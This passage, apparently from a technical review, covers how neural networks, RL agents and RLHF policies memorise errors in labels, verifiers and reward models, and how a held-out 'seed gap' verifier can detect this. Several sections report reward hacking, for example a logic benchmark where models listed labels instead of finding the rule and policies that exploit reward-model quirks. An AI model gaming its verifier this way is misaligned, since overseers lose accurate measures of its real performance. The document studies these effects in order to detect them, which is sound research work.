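Here pᵢ is the current prediction, ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ measures its overlap with past predictions, and λ sets the strength of the term. A larger overlap lowers the loss. If the network first recognised a mislabelled cat as a cat, the new term pulls its prediction back towards "cat" while the label pulls it towards "dog". The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 test images. Liu and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training from an earlier paper.

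| Labels selected for random replacement | Ordinary training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| 40% | 81.9 | 89.2 |
| 60% | 74.1 | 86.1 |
| 80% | 53.8 | 73.9 |

Each figure is a mean over five draws of the noise, which correspond to five verifier seeds. With the added term, the standard deviation over these draws was at most 0.6 points, so which labels were wrong made little difference to accuracy. The same five models would have been enough for the crossed design, because scoring each model's predictions on the training images against the other four sets of labels would have taken no further training.

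### The time course in 369 runs

Baygorrea and Gomes give the most detailed figures on when memorisation happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers and 669,706 parameters on the 60,000 MNIST training images for 200 epochs. In the main experiment, they used wrong-label rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, with ten seeds at each rate. The 89 main runs also included other kinds of noise. In another 280 exploratory runs, they varied the dataset, noise and training method.

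Each figure in the table is a mean over ten runs, except the seed gap in the last column, which is calculated from the study's final figures. The seed gap is the gap expected if a second labeller with the same error rate had marked the network's answers to the training images.

| Wrong labels | Best accuracy on new images (epoch) | Final accuracy on new images | Epoch at which 10% / 50% / 90% were memorised | Memorised at the end | Implied seed gap |
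|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% (5.6) | 85.5% | 11.0 / 18.2 / 44.2 | 97.9% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 96.5% (4.9) | 65.9% | 12.0 / 20.1 / 44.5 | 98.0% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 94.8% (4.1) | 43.0% | 11.8 / 20.9 / 49.8 | 97.4% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 86.3% (3.1) | 20.0% | 10.3 / 23.2 / 71.8 | 96.2% | 0.85 |

At epoch 5, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels at any of these rates. Even with 80% of labels wrong, they predicted the true class for 82.8% of the mislabelled images. This is possible because the wrong labels were spread evenly over nine classes, so each wrong class had only about 9% of the labels, while the true class had 20%.

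By the end of training, the networks misread new digits almost as often as the labeller had mislabelled the training digits. Memorised random errors produce no gap on new images, so the gap there can be zero even when accuracy has fallen by 66 points, as in the last row. Memorisation would show up as a gap on the training images, and the damage it does shows up as lower accuracy on new ones.

In the main experiment, which used Adam, no noisy run matched 99.9% of its training labels, the study's threshold for a complete fit. When Baygorrea and Gomes used stochastic gradient descent instead, every run reached the threshold, and the noisy runs did so at a median epoch between 113 and 122. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, only one of ten runs with 80% wrong labels had memorised 90% of the wrong labels by the end. The epochs in the table are therefore a poor guide to when training with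 another network or dataset would reach the same stage.

### The hypotheses that failed

Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses before the main runs, with a criterion for each, but did not deposit them in a public registry. Five passed, four failed and the protocol could not test one. Most of the five that did not pass concern *statistical complexity*, a summary of the network's predicted probabilities. It is zero when the network is certain or spreads its probability evenly, and positive in between. It requires no correct labels and no second labeller, so it would have been an easy substitute for either.

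| Hypothesis | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of variation between predictions both peak while the network is memorising | Each does so in at least 80% of runs | 100% and 55% |
| Complexity identifies mislabelled images about as well as the best established score | At most 0.02 worse on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance | 0.318 worse |
| The timing of the complexity peak does not depend on the exact formula or on rescaling the network's outputs | Rank correlation of at least 0.8 | 0.80 and 0.84 for other formulas; 0.46 and 0.75 after rescaling |
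| The path of the average prediction is stable across run seeds | Variation within a noise rate is under half the smallest difference between rates | 2.30 times that difference |
| After a complete fit, complexity no longer separates noisy runs from clean ones | A score of at most 0.6, where 0.5 is chance | Not testable, because no noisy run reached a complete fit |

Some of these criteria were harder to meet than others. The established scores in the second row have an advantage because they use the noisy label as well as the prediction, and Baygorrea and Gomes acknowledge that the fourth criterion was hard to meet. But simpler scores that ignore the labels, as complexity does, also did better than complexity. One example is how much a prediction varied over training. In the later runs that did reach a complete fit, complexity still separated noisy from clean runs perfectly, contrary to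 the fifth hypothesis.

These failures mean that a tester without correct labels cannot rely on complexity in place of a second labeller. They give no reason to doubt the memorised fraction itself, which can only be computed with the correct labels.

### Shuffled labels as a held-out labeller

One of the study's statistical checks comes close to a seed gap on the training images. Baygorrea and Gomes shuffled the training labels among the images within each true class, then tested whether the network's predictions carried more information about the original labels than about the shuffled ones. A shuffled set works as a held-out labeller because it has the same error rate and mix of wrong classes as the original, but most of its errors fall on different images.

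They made 100 such shuffles at each check. Once a network had memorised 10% of the wrong labels, the information about the actual labels exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffles in 99% of checks. Baygorrea and Gomes note that this was to be expected, since the network had trained on those labels. They report information instead of agreement, but the gap in agreement can be calculated. With 40% wrong labels, a network that had memorised every label would match all the actual labels and about 38% of a shuffled set, a gap of 62 points. A tester who has the correct labels can use such shuffles to produce any number of closely matched held-out labellers.

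A second labeller also corrects for coincidental matches. Under pair-flip noise, where a corrupted 3 always becomes a 4, networks trained with 40% wrong labels repeated 21.0% of them after one epoch. The rate expected by chance was 19.4%, because the networks were already misclassifying some digits as the next class, whether or not the labeller had done so. The raw memorised fraction would therefore overstate memorisation, but the seed gap would be close to zero, because a second pair-flip labeller's errors would coincide with the networks' outputs about as often.

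A random-label control that is supposed to contain no pattern has to draw its labels from all the classes, including the correct one. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew every label from the nine incorrect classes, the networks learned to avoid the true class, and accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When they drew labels from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%. The networks also memorised fewer of these labels, 86% compared with 96% when the correct class was excluded.

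### Stopping before memorisation

Since accuracy peaks before most wrong labels are memorised, stopping early can avoid the later loss of accuracy. It helps less when the labels are reliable. With the original labels, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the accuracy of their network without regularisation fell from a peak of 63.16% during training to 59.80% at the end.

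A faulty labeller can be good enough to decide when to stop training, provided it labels new items. Diochnos distinguishes a model's *risk*, its error rate against the correct labels, from its *disagreement rate* with a labeller that may be wrong. If the labeller flips binary labels at random with a fixed probability below one half, models rank in the same order by expected disagreement rate as by risk. With 20% of labels flipped, models with risks of 5% and 10% have expected disagreement rates of 23% and 26%, so the gap narrows from five percentage points to three but the order stays the same.

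The ranking can fail on the training items, where a complete memoriser scores better than a model that learned the truth.

Baygorrea and Gomes's results agree with this. They stopped training at the epoch with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels. At noise rates from 20% to 80%, the resulting model was at most 2.0 percentage points less accurate than the model from the best epoch, while training to the end gave a model 12.0 to 66.3 points less accurate. Another rule, Label Wave, needs no extra labels. It stops training when the share of training images whose predicted class changes between epochs reaches its first minimum. The model chosen by its best version was at most 1.1 points less accurate than the one from the best epoch.

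### Human labellers

Simulated errors are spread randomly across images, but people and automatic labelling systems tend to mislabel particular kinds of item. Liu and colleagues also tested their added term on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites. Its labels were taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of them are wrong. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%, about half the improvement on CIFAR-10 with a similar rate of simulated errors.

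One possible reason is that the network learns errors that depend on the product type along with the task, so its early predictions already contain them. But the datasets and networks also differ in other ways. Class-dependent errors alone do not make the method fail, since it gained ten points on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested language models on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training set, and the models often generalised poorly. This test differs from a seed gap because the annotators had written text for the examples as well as supplying the answers. A new annotator therefore brought new items, perhaps with harder questions or a different writing style, so a model could have done worse on them without having memorised any labelling errors.

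The studies therefore made different comparisons, and only the shuffling check kept the training items fixed while changing the errors.

| Study | Items used | Labels used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | New images | Correct labels |
| Arpit and colleagues | Validation images | Correct labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Training images | Correct labels |
| Baygorrea and Gomes | Training images | Correct labels and shuffled noisy labels |
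| Baygorrea and Gomes | New images | Correct labels and newly drawn noisy labels |
| Geva and colleagues | Examples from new annotators | The new annotators' own answers |

CIFAR-10N, a dataset from Wei and colleagues (2022), would allow a closer test with human errors, because it has several human labels for each image. A tester could train a network on one set of labels, then score its predictions on the training images against that set and a second one. The original CIFAR-10 labels could stand in for the correct answers, so the same run would also give the memorised fraction. Some images probably confuse most people in the same way, and the gap between the two scores would miss any errors that both sets share.

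Two people may label the same items differently without either being wrong. Suppose two moderators label comments as acceptable or offensive and disagree on 15% of them. On 10% of comments, they disagree because the first moderator is consistently stricter about borderline language. The other 5% are slips, half by each moderator. A model that learns the first moderator's standard will agree with her on all the borderline comments, so its agreement with her will be 10 points higher than with the second moderator, on both training comments and new ones.

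If the model has also memorised the first moderator's slips, the gap on the training comments rises to 15 points. On new comments it stays at 10, because the model cannot predict where she will slip. The 5-point difference between the gaps comes from memorising individual errors. The tester can check this interpretation by asking her to relabel some of the training comments without seeing her earlier answers. If it is right, she should mostly repeat her judgements on borderline language and correct her slips.

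## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A model trained by reinforcement learning is exposed only to the verifier errors that its own outputs trigger, whereas a classifier trains on every wrong label in its dataset, whatever it predicts. As the model changes, it can trigger some of these errors more often and avoid others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this using two sets of outputs for each prompt, the correct ones and the wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Both sets stay fixed throughout training, but the model can learn to sample from each more or less often. Training raises the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and a shift towards either set raises it equally.

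This description assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If it does reject some, the model can also raise its score by favouring the correct outputs that this verifier accepts.

### A gap without a loss of accuracy

Suppose a model trains on a puzzle such as Countdown, where many arithmetic expressions can reach the target number. Verifier A rejects 10% of correct expressions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A hash of the puzzle and the expression determines each verdict, so an expression always gets the same verdict on a given puzzle. Verifier B has the same error rates but a different seed.

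After training, A accepts 95 of every 100 outputs, of which 85 are correct and 10 are wrong. It rejects the other five, which are all wrong. B had no part in training, so on average it still accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Outputs | Number | Accepted by A | Accepted by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 85 | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
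| All | 100 | 95 | 78 | 17 |

The model scores 0.95 under A and 0.78 under B, a gap of 0.17. Half of the gap comes from correct outputs, because the model has learned which correct expressions A accepts. Avoiding the ones A rejects need not lower its accuracy, since each puzzle has other correct expressions. A model that was always right and had learned to avoid all of A's false negatives would score 1.00 under A and 0.90 under B, a gap of 0.10.

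Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, *s* the share of correct outputs that A accepts, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that A accepts. Then

gap = a[s − (1 − ρ₁)] + (1 − a)(w − ρ₀).

Only the second term involves wrong outputs that earn a reward. A tester who has the correct answers can calculate the two terms separately. Without them, the tester can check a sample of the outputs that A accepts and B rejects. In the example, such outputs make up 17.5% of the total, and nearly half of them are correct.

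The first term is not always harmless. If a problem has only one correct answer and A rejects it, the model can earn a reward only by giving a wrong answer that A accepts. Suppose A rejects the correct answer to 10 of 100 such problems. A model with the scores in the table would be right on 85 of the other 90 problems and on none of these 10. With the same success rate on all 100, it would have been right on about 94, so A's errors would have lowered its accuracy by about nine points.

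Training also changes A's error rates on the model's outputs. In the example, A's false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 67%, and its false-negative rate has fallen from 10% to zero. A and B still make the same total number of errors, ten in every 100 outputs. All of A's are false positives, while B makes 8.5 false negatives and 1.5 false positives. A tester who compared only the overall error rates would see no sign that the model had adapted to A.

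*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, in which a buggy verifier and a strict one mark the same outputs. Its "reward-correctness gap" is the average reward from the buggy verifier minus the share of outputs that the strict one accepts. If the strict verifier were perfect, the gap in the example would be 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The same calculation for B gives −0.07, and the difference between the two is the seed gap. The paper calls an output that only the buggy verifier accepts an "exploit candidate", because the strict verifier may also be wrong.

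With real verifiers, error rates can also change because the outputs have changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of the wrong outputs from weaker models, but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Both differences can arise without a model having trained on that verifier, and a held-out verifier of the same kind would probably show them too. This is another reason to compare the two verifiers on the same saved outputs rather than on outputs from different stages of training.

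### Wrong entries in the answer key

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined how language models respond to a partly wrong answer key. It used 2,048 training problems in most experiments, and replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer to the same problem. The model could therefore produce these wrong answers, which makes them active labels in Yang and colleagues' terms.

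The study covered seven combinations of model and subject. Training reward generally fell as the share of wrong entries rose, as expected if a model learns the true answers. Llama on mathematics was the exception, with nearly identical reward curves at every level of corruption. The study cites this as evidence that Llama memorised the wrong answers. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong entries in mathematics and science, while Llama, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse at 50%.

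However, as with Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, the model already preferred these answers, so high reward alone does not show what training added. A second key, with wrong entries chosen in the same way for other problems, would provide a comparison. The untrained model would match both keys about equally often, so any gap that appeared during training would have to come from the first key's errors.

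A model's repeated attempts at a problem can also help correct the answer key. Yang and colleagues replace an entry with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of attempts has been rising and it was also the most common answer in earlier updates. With inactive labels for half of the problems, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. With 10% wrong labels, the improvement was only 0.4 points.

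They also derive a limit on the share of wrong labels below which correct answers gain on the wrong ones early in training:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning from the correctly labelled problems helps with the others. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The result assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. When training rewrites the key in this way, a tester should keep a copy of the original to use as verifier A, since the rewritten key has different errors.

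### Scrambled rewards in control tasks

Researchers were testing agents with fixed reward errors in 2018, before RLVR existed. In Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's randomised-reward test, for example, the environment seed fixes the reward multipliers. In Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, each of three ranges of the pole's angle has a probability p of receiving a multiplier between −1 and 1.

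The agents trained on either 1 or 100 seeds, with p set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and were then scored with the original reward. Each result is an average over five runs. With one seed, the agents learned the scrambled reward, most noticeably when p was 0.5 or 1. With 100 seeds, they mostly learned the true reward, but performance collapsed at p = 1. The results were similar for Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a target, although the single-seed runs varied much more.

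Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the difference to the network lacking the capacity to memorise 100 sets of multipliers. Averaging probably also contributes. The multipliers have a mean of zero, so over many seeds the average reward in each range is 1 − p times the original. Half of the true signal remains at p = 0.5 and none at p = 1, where performance collapsed. An agent can exploit one seed's multipliers only if it recognises which of the 100 seeds it is in, and in these tasks the main clue is the starting state. If it cannot recognise the seed, the fixed errors average out as though the verifier drew new ones each time.

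Cartpole has a weakness as a test of memorisation, as they point out. The original reward is one point for every step that the pole stays up. An agent that finds any positive reward can collect more of it by prolonging the episode, which also earns a high score on the original task. For example, if the three multipliers are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, an agent that keeps the pole in the first range has learned the scrambled reward perfectly and also gets the maximum score under the original one.

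Testing this agent on a held-out seed would reveal the memorisation. If the tester kept the starting state and redrew the multipliers, the first range would give zero reward on average, and the agent would lose its reward of 0.9 per step. As in the Countdown example, the gap would be large even though the agent would do no worse on the real task.

In a version with images, an agent uncovered a handwritten digit piece by piece and then named it. When the labels of 10,000 training images were randomised, the agent could memorise all the labels, but only with a larger network. As the share of random labels rose, it did worse on new images. This matches the results for ordinary classifiers, although the agent also had to choose which parts of each image to look at.

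### Mazes with flipped rewards

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), a concurrent study led by a different Zhang, used simpler worlds and many more seeds. It trained agents to collect valuable objects in a maze and avoid harmful ones. Each maze's level number served as its environment seed. On the training levels, each object's reward changed sign with probability p. The level number also determined which rewards changed sign, so an agent found the same rewards whenever it returned to a maze.

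The rewards were rescaled so that the best possible score was always 2.1, and the test levels had no flipped rewards. The table gives the average scores of the top three agents with convolutional networks on the simplest mazes. Each cell lists the score on training levels first, then the score on new ones.

| Training levels | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
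| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

Without flips, the training score was 2.1 in every row. At a 50% flip rate, an object's appearance does not predict its value, so a high training score can only come from memorisation. The agents memorised 1,000 such levels almost perfectly. With 10,000 levels they succeeded only partly, and a larger convolutional network raised the training score from 1.2 to 1.6.

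The two numbers in a cell come from different mazes as well as different rewards, so the difference between them is not a seed gap. Agents trained on ten levels without flips had no reward errors to memorise, but they memorised the mazes, scoring 2.1 on those levels and −0.1 on new ones. With 10,000 levels and no flips, the two scores were equal, so the difference of 1.3 with 50% flips must come from the flipped rewards.

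A tester would measure a seed gap by returning the agents to their training mazes with a new set of flips. At a 50% flip rate, an agent that had memorised the old rewards would pick up harmful objects about as often as valuable ones and lose most of its score. This test would distinguish memorised rewards from memorised mazes, even with only ten levels.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tried to detect overfitting by adding randomness when they evaluated agents on the training levels. They started the agent in a random place, or replaced its chosen action with its previous one a quarter of the time, but overfitted agents still scored highly. Both methods change the agent's route through the maze but leave the flipped rewards where they were, so they cannot replace a second set of errors. Training with the same randomness did not stop agents from fitting random rewards.

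### Training on leaky code tests

These experiments used artificial errors, but Zhang studied the errors of a real verifier by comparing two test suites for the MBPP programming problems. The original tests accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time, unlike the redrawn flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Zhang registered the main comparison and its criteria before collecting the results.

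Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 250 training problems, using groups of eight programs. Five runs of 400 steps used the original tests for rewards, and five matching runs used the extra MBPP+ tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to mark programs from all ten models on 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, another set of programming problems.

In the runs rewarded by the original tests, 49.97% of the programs passed both suites and 8.82% passed only the original one, so 58.79% earned a reward. In the runs that used the extra tests, 50.42% earned one. The difference of 8.37 points is the reward inflation. On new problems, the models trained with the extra tests did better by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

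Both groups improved on the untrained model, but only by 2.3–2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6–1.7 on HumanEval+. Because training was short and its effects modest, the choice of tests could make only a limited difference. Zhang also notes that five runs per group could not reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

The most direct evidence about memorisation comes from the training problems. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra tests before training. This share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. It should have risen if the models had been learning which wrong programs the original tests accept.

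A check before training predicted which problems would produce rewarded programs that fail the extra tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated, for each problem, the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On the 77 problems the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of all such programs.

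In this study, a "false positive" is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, even if the program is correct. For example, one problem asks for the longest run of capital letters, and 48 of its 102 extra tests had wrong expected answers because of a bug in the reference solution. As Zhang added rules to excuse such failures, the share of false positives judged to be wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Some of the 8.37 points therefore come from correct programs that the extra tests reject.

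### Selecting existing mistakes or learning new ones

A leaky test suite can reward wrong programs that the model was already writing before training. In that case, the suite only selects existing mistakes, and the model has learned nothing from the suite's errors. Training may also make those mistakes more common, or introduce new ones, because they earn a reward. This difference matters when interpreting a seed gap with real verifiers, because selection alone can produce a gap before training starts.

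Zhang's base-model control compares the mistakes of trained and untrained models, and it depends on filtering both in the same way. For one of the 11 persistent mistakes, 39.6% of all the untrained models' programs gave the characteristic wrong output, compared with 97.1% of the trained models' false positives, which are programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The filter, rather than learning, accounts for the whole difference, because the figure for the untrained models was 100% when Zhang filtered their programs in the same way.

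Nine of the 11 mistakes were at least as common before training as after it, but that count depends on how one averages over the study's three model families. The count is seven if the families' programs are pooled, and ten under a rule that guards against very small samples.

The control shows that the kinds of mistake were not new, but a model could still make an old mistake more often. The flat false-positive share is evidence against that, though it is weaker evidence on some problems, where nearly every accepted program was already a false positive and the share had little room to rise. For those problems, a tester should measure false positives as a share of all outputs. In longer runs with a Llama model, one estimate of this rate rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps, while another was consistent with no change. The model was also passing the original tests more often, which could explain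 a rise.

The way GRPO assigns advantages helps to explain why the share stayed flat. When a group contains both a correct program and a false positive, they earn the same reward and advantage, so the update does not favour either. False positives receive all of the positive advantage only when no accepted program in the group passes the extra tests. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, so training put some pressure on the models towards wrong answers. However, the models did not settle on a fixed wrong program. For the largest persistent mistake, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different.

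Exploitation of other natural errors does grow during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models are supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the predicted labels are right. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and the gap between the reward and the true score widened from about step 250. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. The shortcut works on every problem, so each success reinforces it. Egashira and colleagues' injected trigger phrases were easy to exploit for the same reason. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, which probably makes them harder to exploit.

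### The limits of the leaky-test study

Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The false-positive share fell slightly for DeepSeek and stayed flat for Llama. It did not grow in new 800-step runs either, which used three seeds for each model and suite. The evidence against growth is stronger for DeepSeek, where the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

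The models also saw each problem only a few times. The audit's 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of all programs in five runs, so each run produced about 6,400 programs, or 800 groups of eight. With 250 problems, the models saw each one about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800. Baygorrea and Gomes's digit classifiers had memorised almost none of their wrong labels after five passes. Training a digit classifier is very different from reinforcement learning, but a flat share after three visits is weak evidence about what would happen after 50.

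The average could also hide damage on particular problems. On 47 new problems where the original tests were leaky, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, with a gain in all five pairs of runs. However, five problems accounted for 60% of this difference, and with DeepSeek the difference was −1.39 points. Zhang treats the result as exploratory. All of these findings come from short programming problems and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

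The two suites differ in strictness, so the study is not a seed-gap test. The original suite accepts more programs even from a model that has trained on neither suite. The 8.37 points therefore combine this difference with any effect of training. A crossed design would use both suites to mark the training programs of both groups.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the Qwen models rewarded by the original tests would have passed the extra tests. In the runs rewarded by the extra tests, about 1.25% of rewarded programs failed the original tests, averaged over the three model families. If the Qwen models rewarded by the original tests wrote programs that pass only the extra tests at a similar rate, about 50.6% of their training programs would have passed the extra tests, compared with 50.4% for the models trained on the extra tests. On this estimate, training on a suite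 gave the models no advantage on that suite, and the reward inflation comes almost entirely from the original tests being easier to pass.

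## Policies trained against learned reward models

The two test suites in Zhang's study differed in strictness, which made their scores hard to compare. Reward models can be matched more closely, because a tester can train two of them by the same method and get verifiers with similar accuracy but different mistakes. Researchers made several such comparisons between 2022 and 2024, while studying how to train chat models on human preferences.

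A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person preferred. It gives every response a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which response people will choose:

P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. A language model, called the *policy*, then learns to write responses with high scores. The reward model usually stays the same during this stage and gives identical responses identical scores, so its errors are fixed. These errors also tend to depend on features of the response, so the seed gap can appear on new prompts too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

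Scores from two reward models are not directly comparable. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its predictions unchanged, so each model may have a different zero point. Comparing improvements removes this difference:

gap = [A(trained) − A(untrained)] − [B(trained) − B(untrained)].

A(trained) is the average score that reward model A gives to the trained policy's responses. If one reward model's scores are more spread out than another's, the tester can first divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the untrained policy's responses.

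### Mistakes in the preference labels

The reward model can fit mistakes in its preference labels, and the policy can then fit the resulting errors in the reward model.

Preference labels are noisy because people often disagree about which response is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements are differences of taste, but the reward model trains on the labels either way.

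In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured the first stage directly. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each on a different subset of a preference dataset, so that each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the person's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it.

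Across two datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, high memorisation scores were rare. The reward models mostly memorised pairs that should have been easy, in which users had rated one response far above the other. They also learned artefacts of data collection. In one dataset, 21 chat models had written the responses. The reward models learned to favour the style of some of these chat models, and memorised pairs in which users had preferred a response from a less favoured one. In the other dataset, memorisation was higher for pairs from a group of users recruited almost entirely in a second wave.

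This score counts correct labels as well as wrong ones, so it is not the memorised fraction. Verhoeven and colleagues also kept all of a user's pairs together when they drew the subsets, so the score includes what the model learned about that user's taste from the user's other pairs.

Studies that flip known labels could report what fraction of the flips the model memorised, but they have usually measured accuracy, which is not very sensitive to the flips. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses shrank faster, halving when 16.3% of labels were wrong for one reward model and 32.6% for another. At 50%, the labels contained no information about preferences, and scores correlated more strongly with response length. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained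 an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%.

Accuracy on clean labels can also be a poor predictor of results in the second stage. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped some of the labels on preference pairs, then compared methods that train a policy directly on those pairs, without a separate reward model. The two methods with the highest preference accuracy produced responses with the lowest win rates.

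### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model's memorised label for a single pair probably has little direct effect on the policy, which writes its own responses and is unlikely to reproduce either one in the pair. Errors that the reward model generalises to other responses matter more. For example, a few wrong labels that happen to favour long answers can teach the reward model to prefer length, and the policy can then make all its answers longer.

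The second stage can also make rare errors common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score responses that differ more and more from them as the policy changes. For the same reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough, since the reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that training will steer the policy towards.

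What a second reward model can detect depends on how it differs from the first.

| Difference between the reward models | Errors that can appear in the gap |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Chance effects of fine-tuning |
| Preference data | Mistakes in one model's labels, and chance in which comparisons it trained on |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Chance effects of pretraining and fine-tuning |

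If both models train on the same labels, they may fit the same wrong ones, and those errors will not appear in the gap.

### The split-data test

Bai and colleagues considered human comparisons of successive versions of the policy the rigorous way to test a reward model, but collecting them was slow and expensive. They instead adapted the usual split into training and test data, using about 140,000 existing preference comparisons of how helpful or harmful responses were.

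1. They split the comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 each.
2. They trained separate reward models on each half, which they called "train PMs" and "test PMs" (PM stands for preference model). Each kind came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.
3. They trained policies to get high scores from a train PM, with a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model.
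4. They scored each policy with both kinds of PM throughout its training.
5. They looked for the point at which the two scores parted.

One set of experiments trained policies of all seven sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter PM, and the other trained each policy against a PM of its own size. Test PMs of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set.

In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first, and later the test score fell behind. In the main example, the scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test preference model.

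Only comparisons between preference models (PMs) of the same size are close to a seed gap, because a larger test PM is also more accurate. The PMs typically trained for one epoch, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual comparisons. The divergence more likely came from general tendencies that each PM learned from its half of the data. The divergence does not show that the policy got worse, since a gap also opens when the test PM's score rises more slowly than the training PM's.

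Bai and colleagues warn that the experiments are not conclusive, because the train and test PMs may fail in the same way. The same crowdworkers contributed to the whole dataset and often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Both PMs could have learned to reward such links, in which case a policy that produced them would score higher under both. In later experiments with repeated rounds of new data, crowdworkers did prefer the trained policies, but not by the margin the PM scores predicted. Agreement between two PMs therefore does not replace checking a sample with people.

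### Changing only the seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) kept the preference data the same and changed the random seeds. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using five seeds for each size. The pretraining seed determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

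The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness, with data from Bai and colleagues), and writing news summaries consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). On validation data from the same source as the training data, the reward models for each task were almost equally accurate, which made them well matched for measuring a seed gap. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

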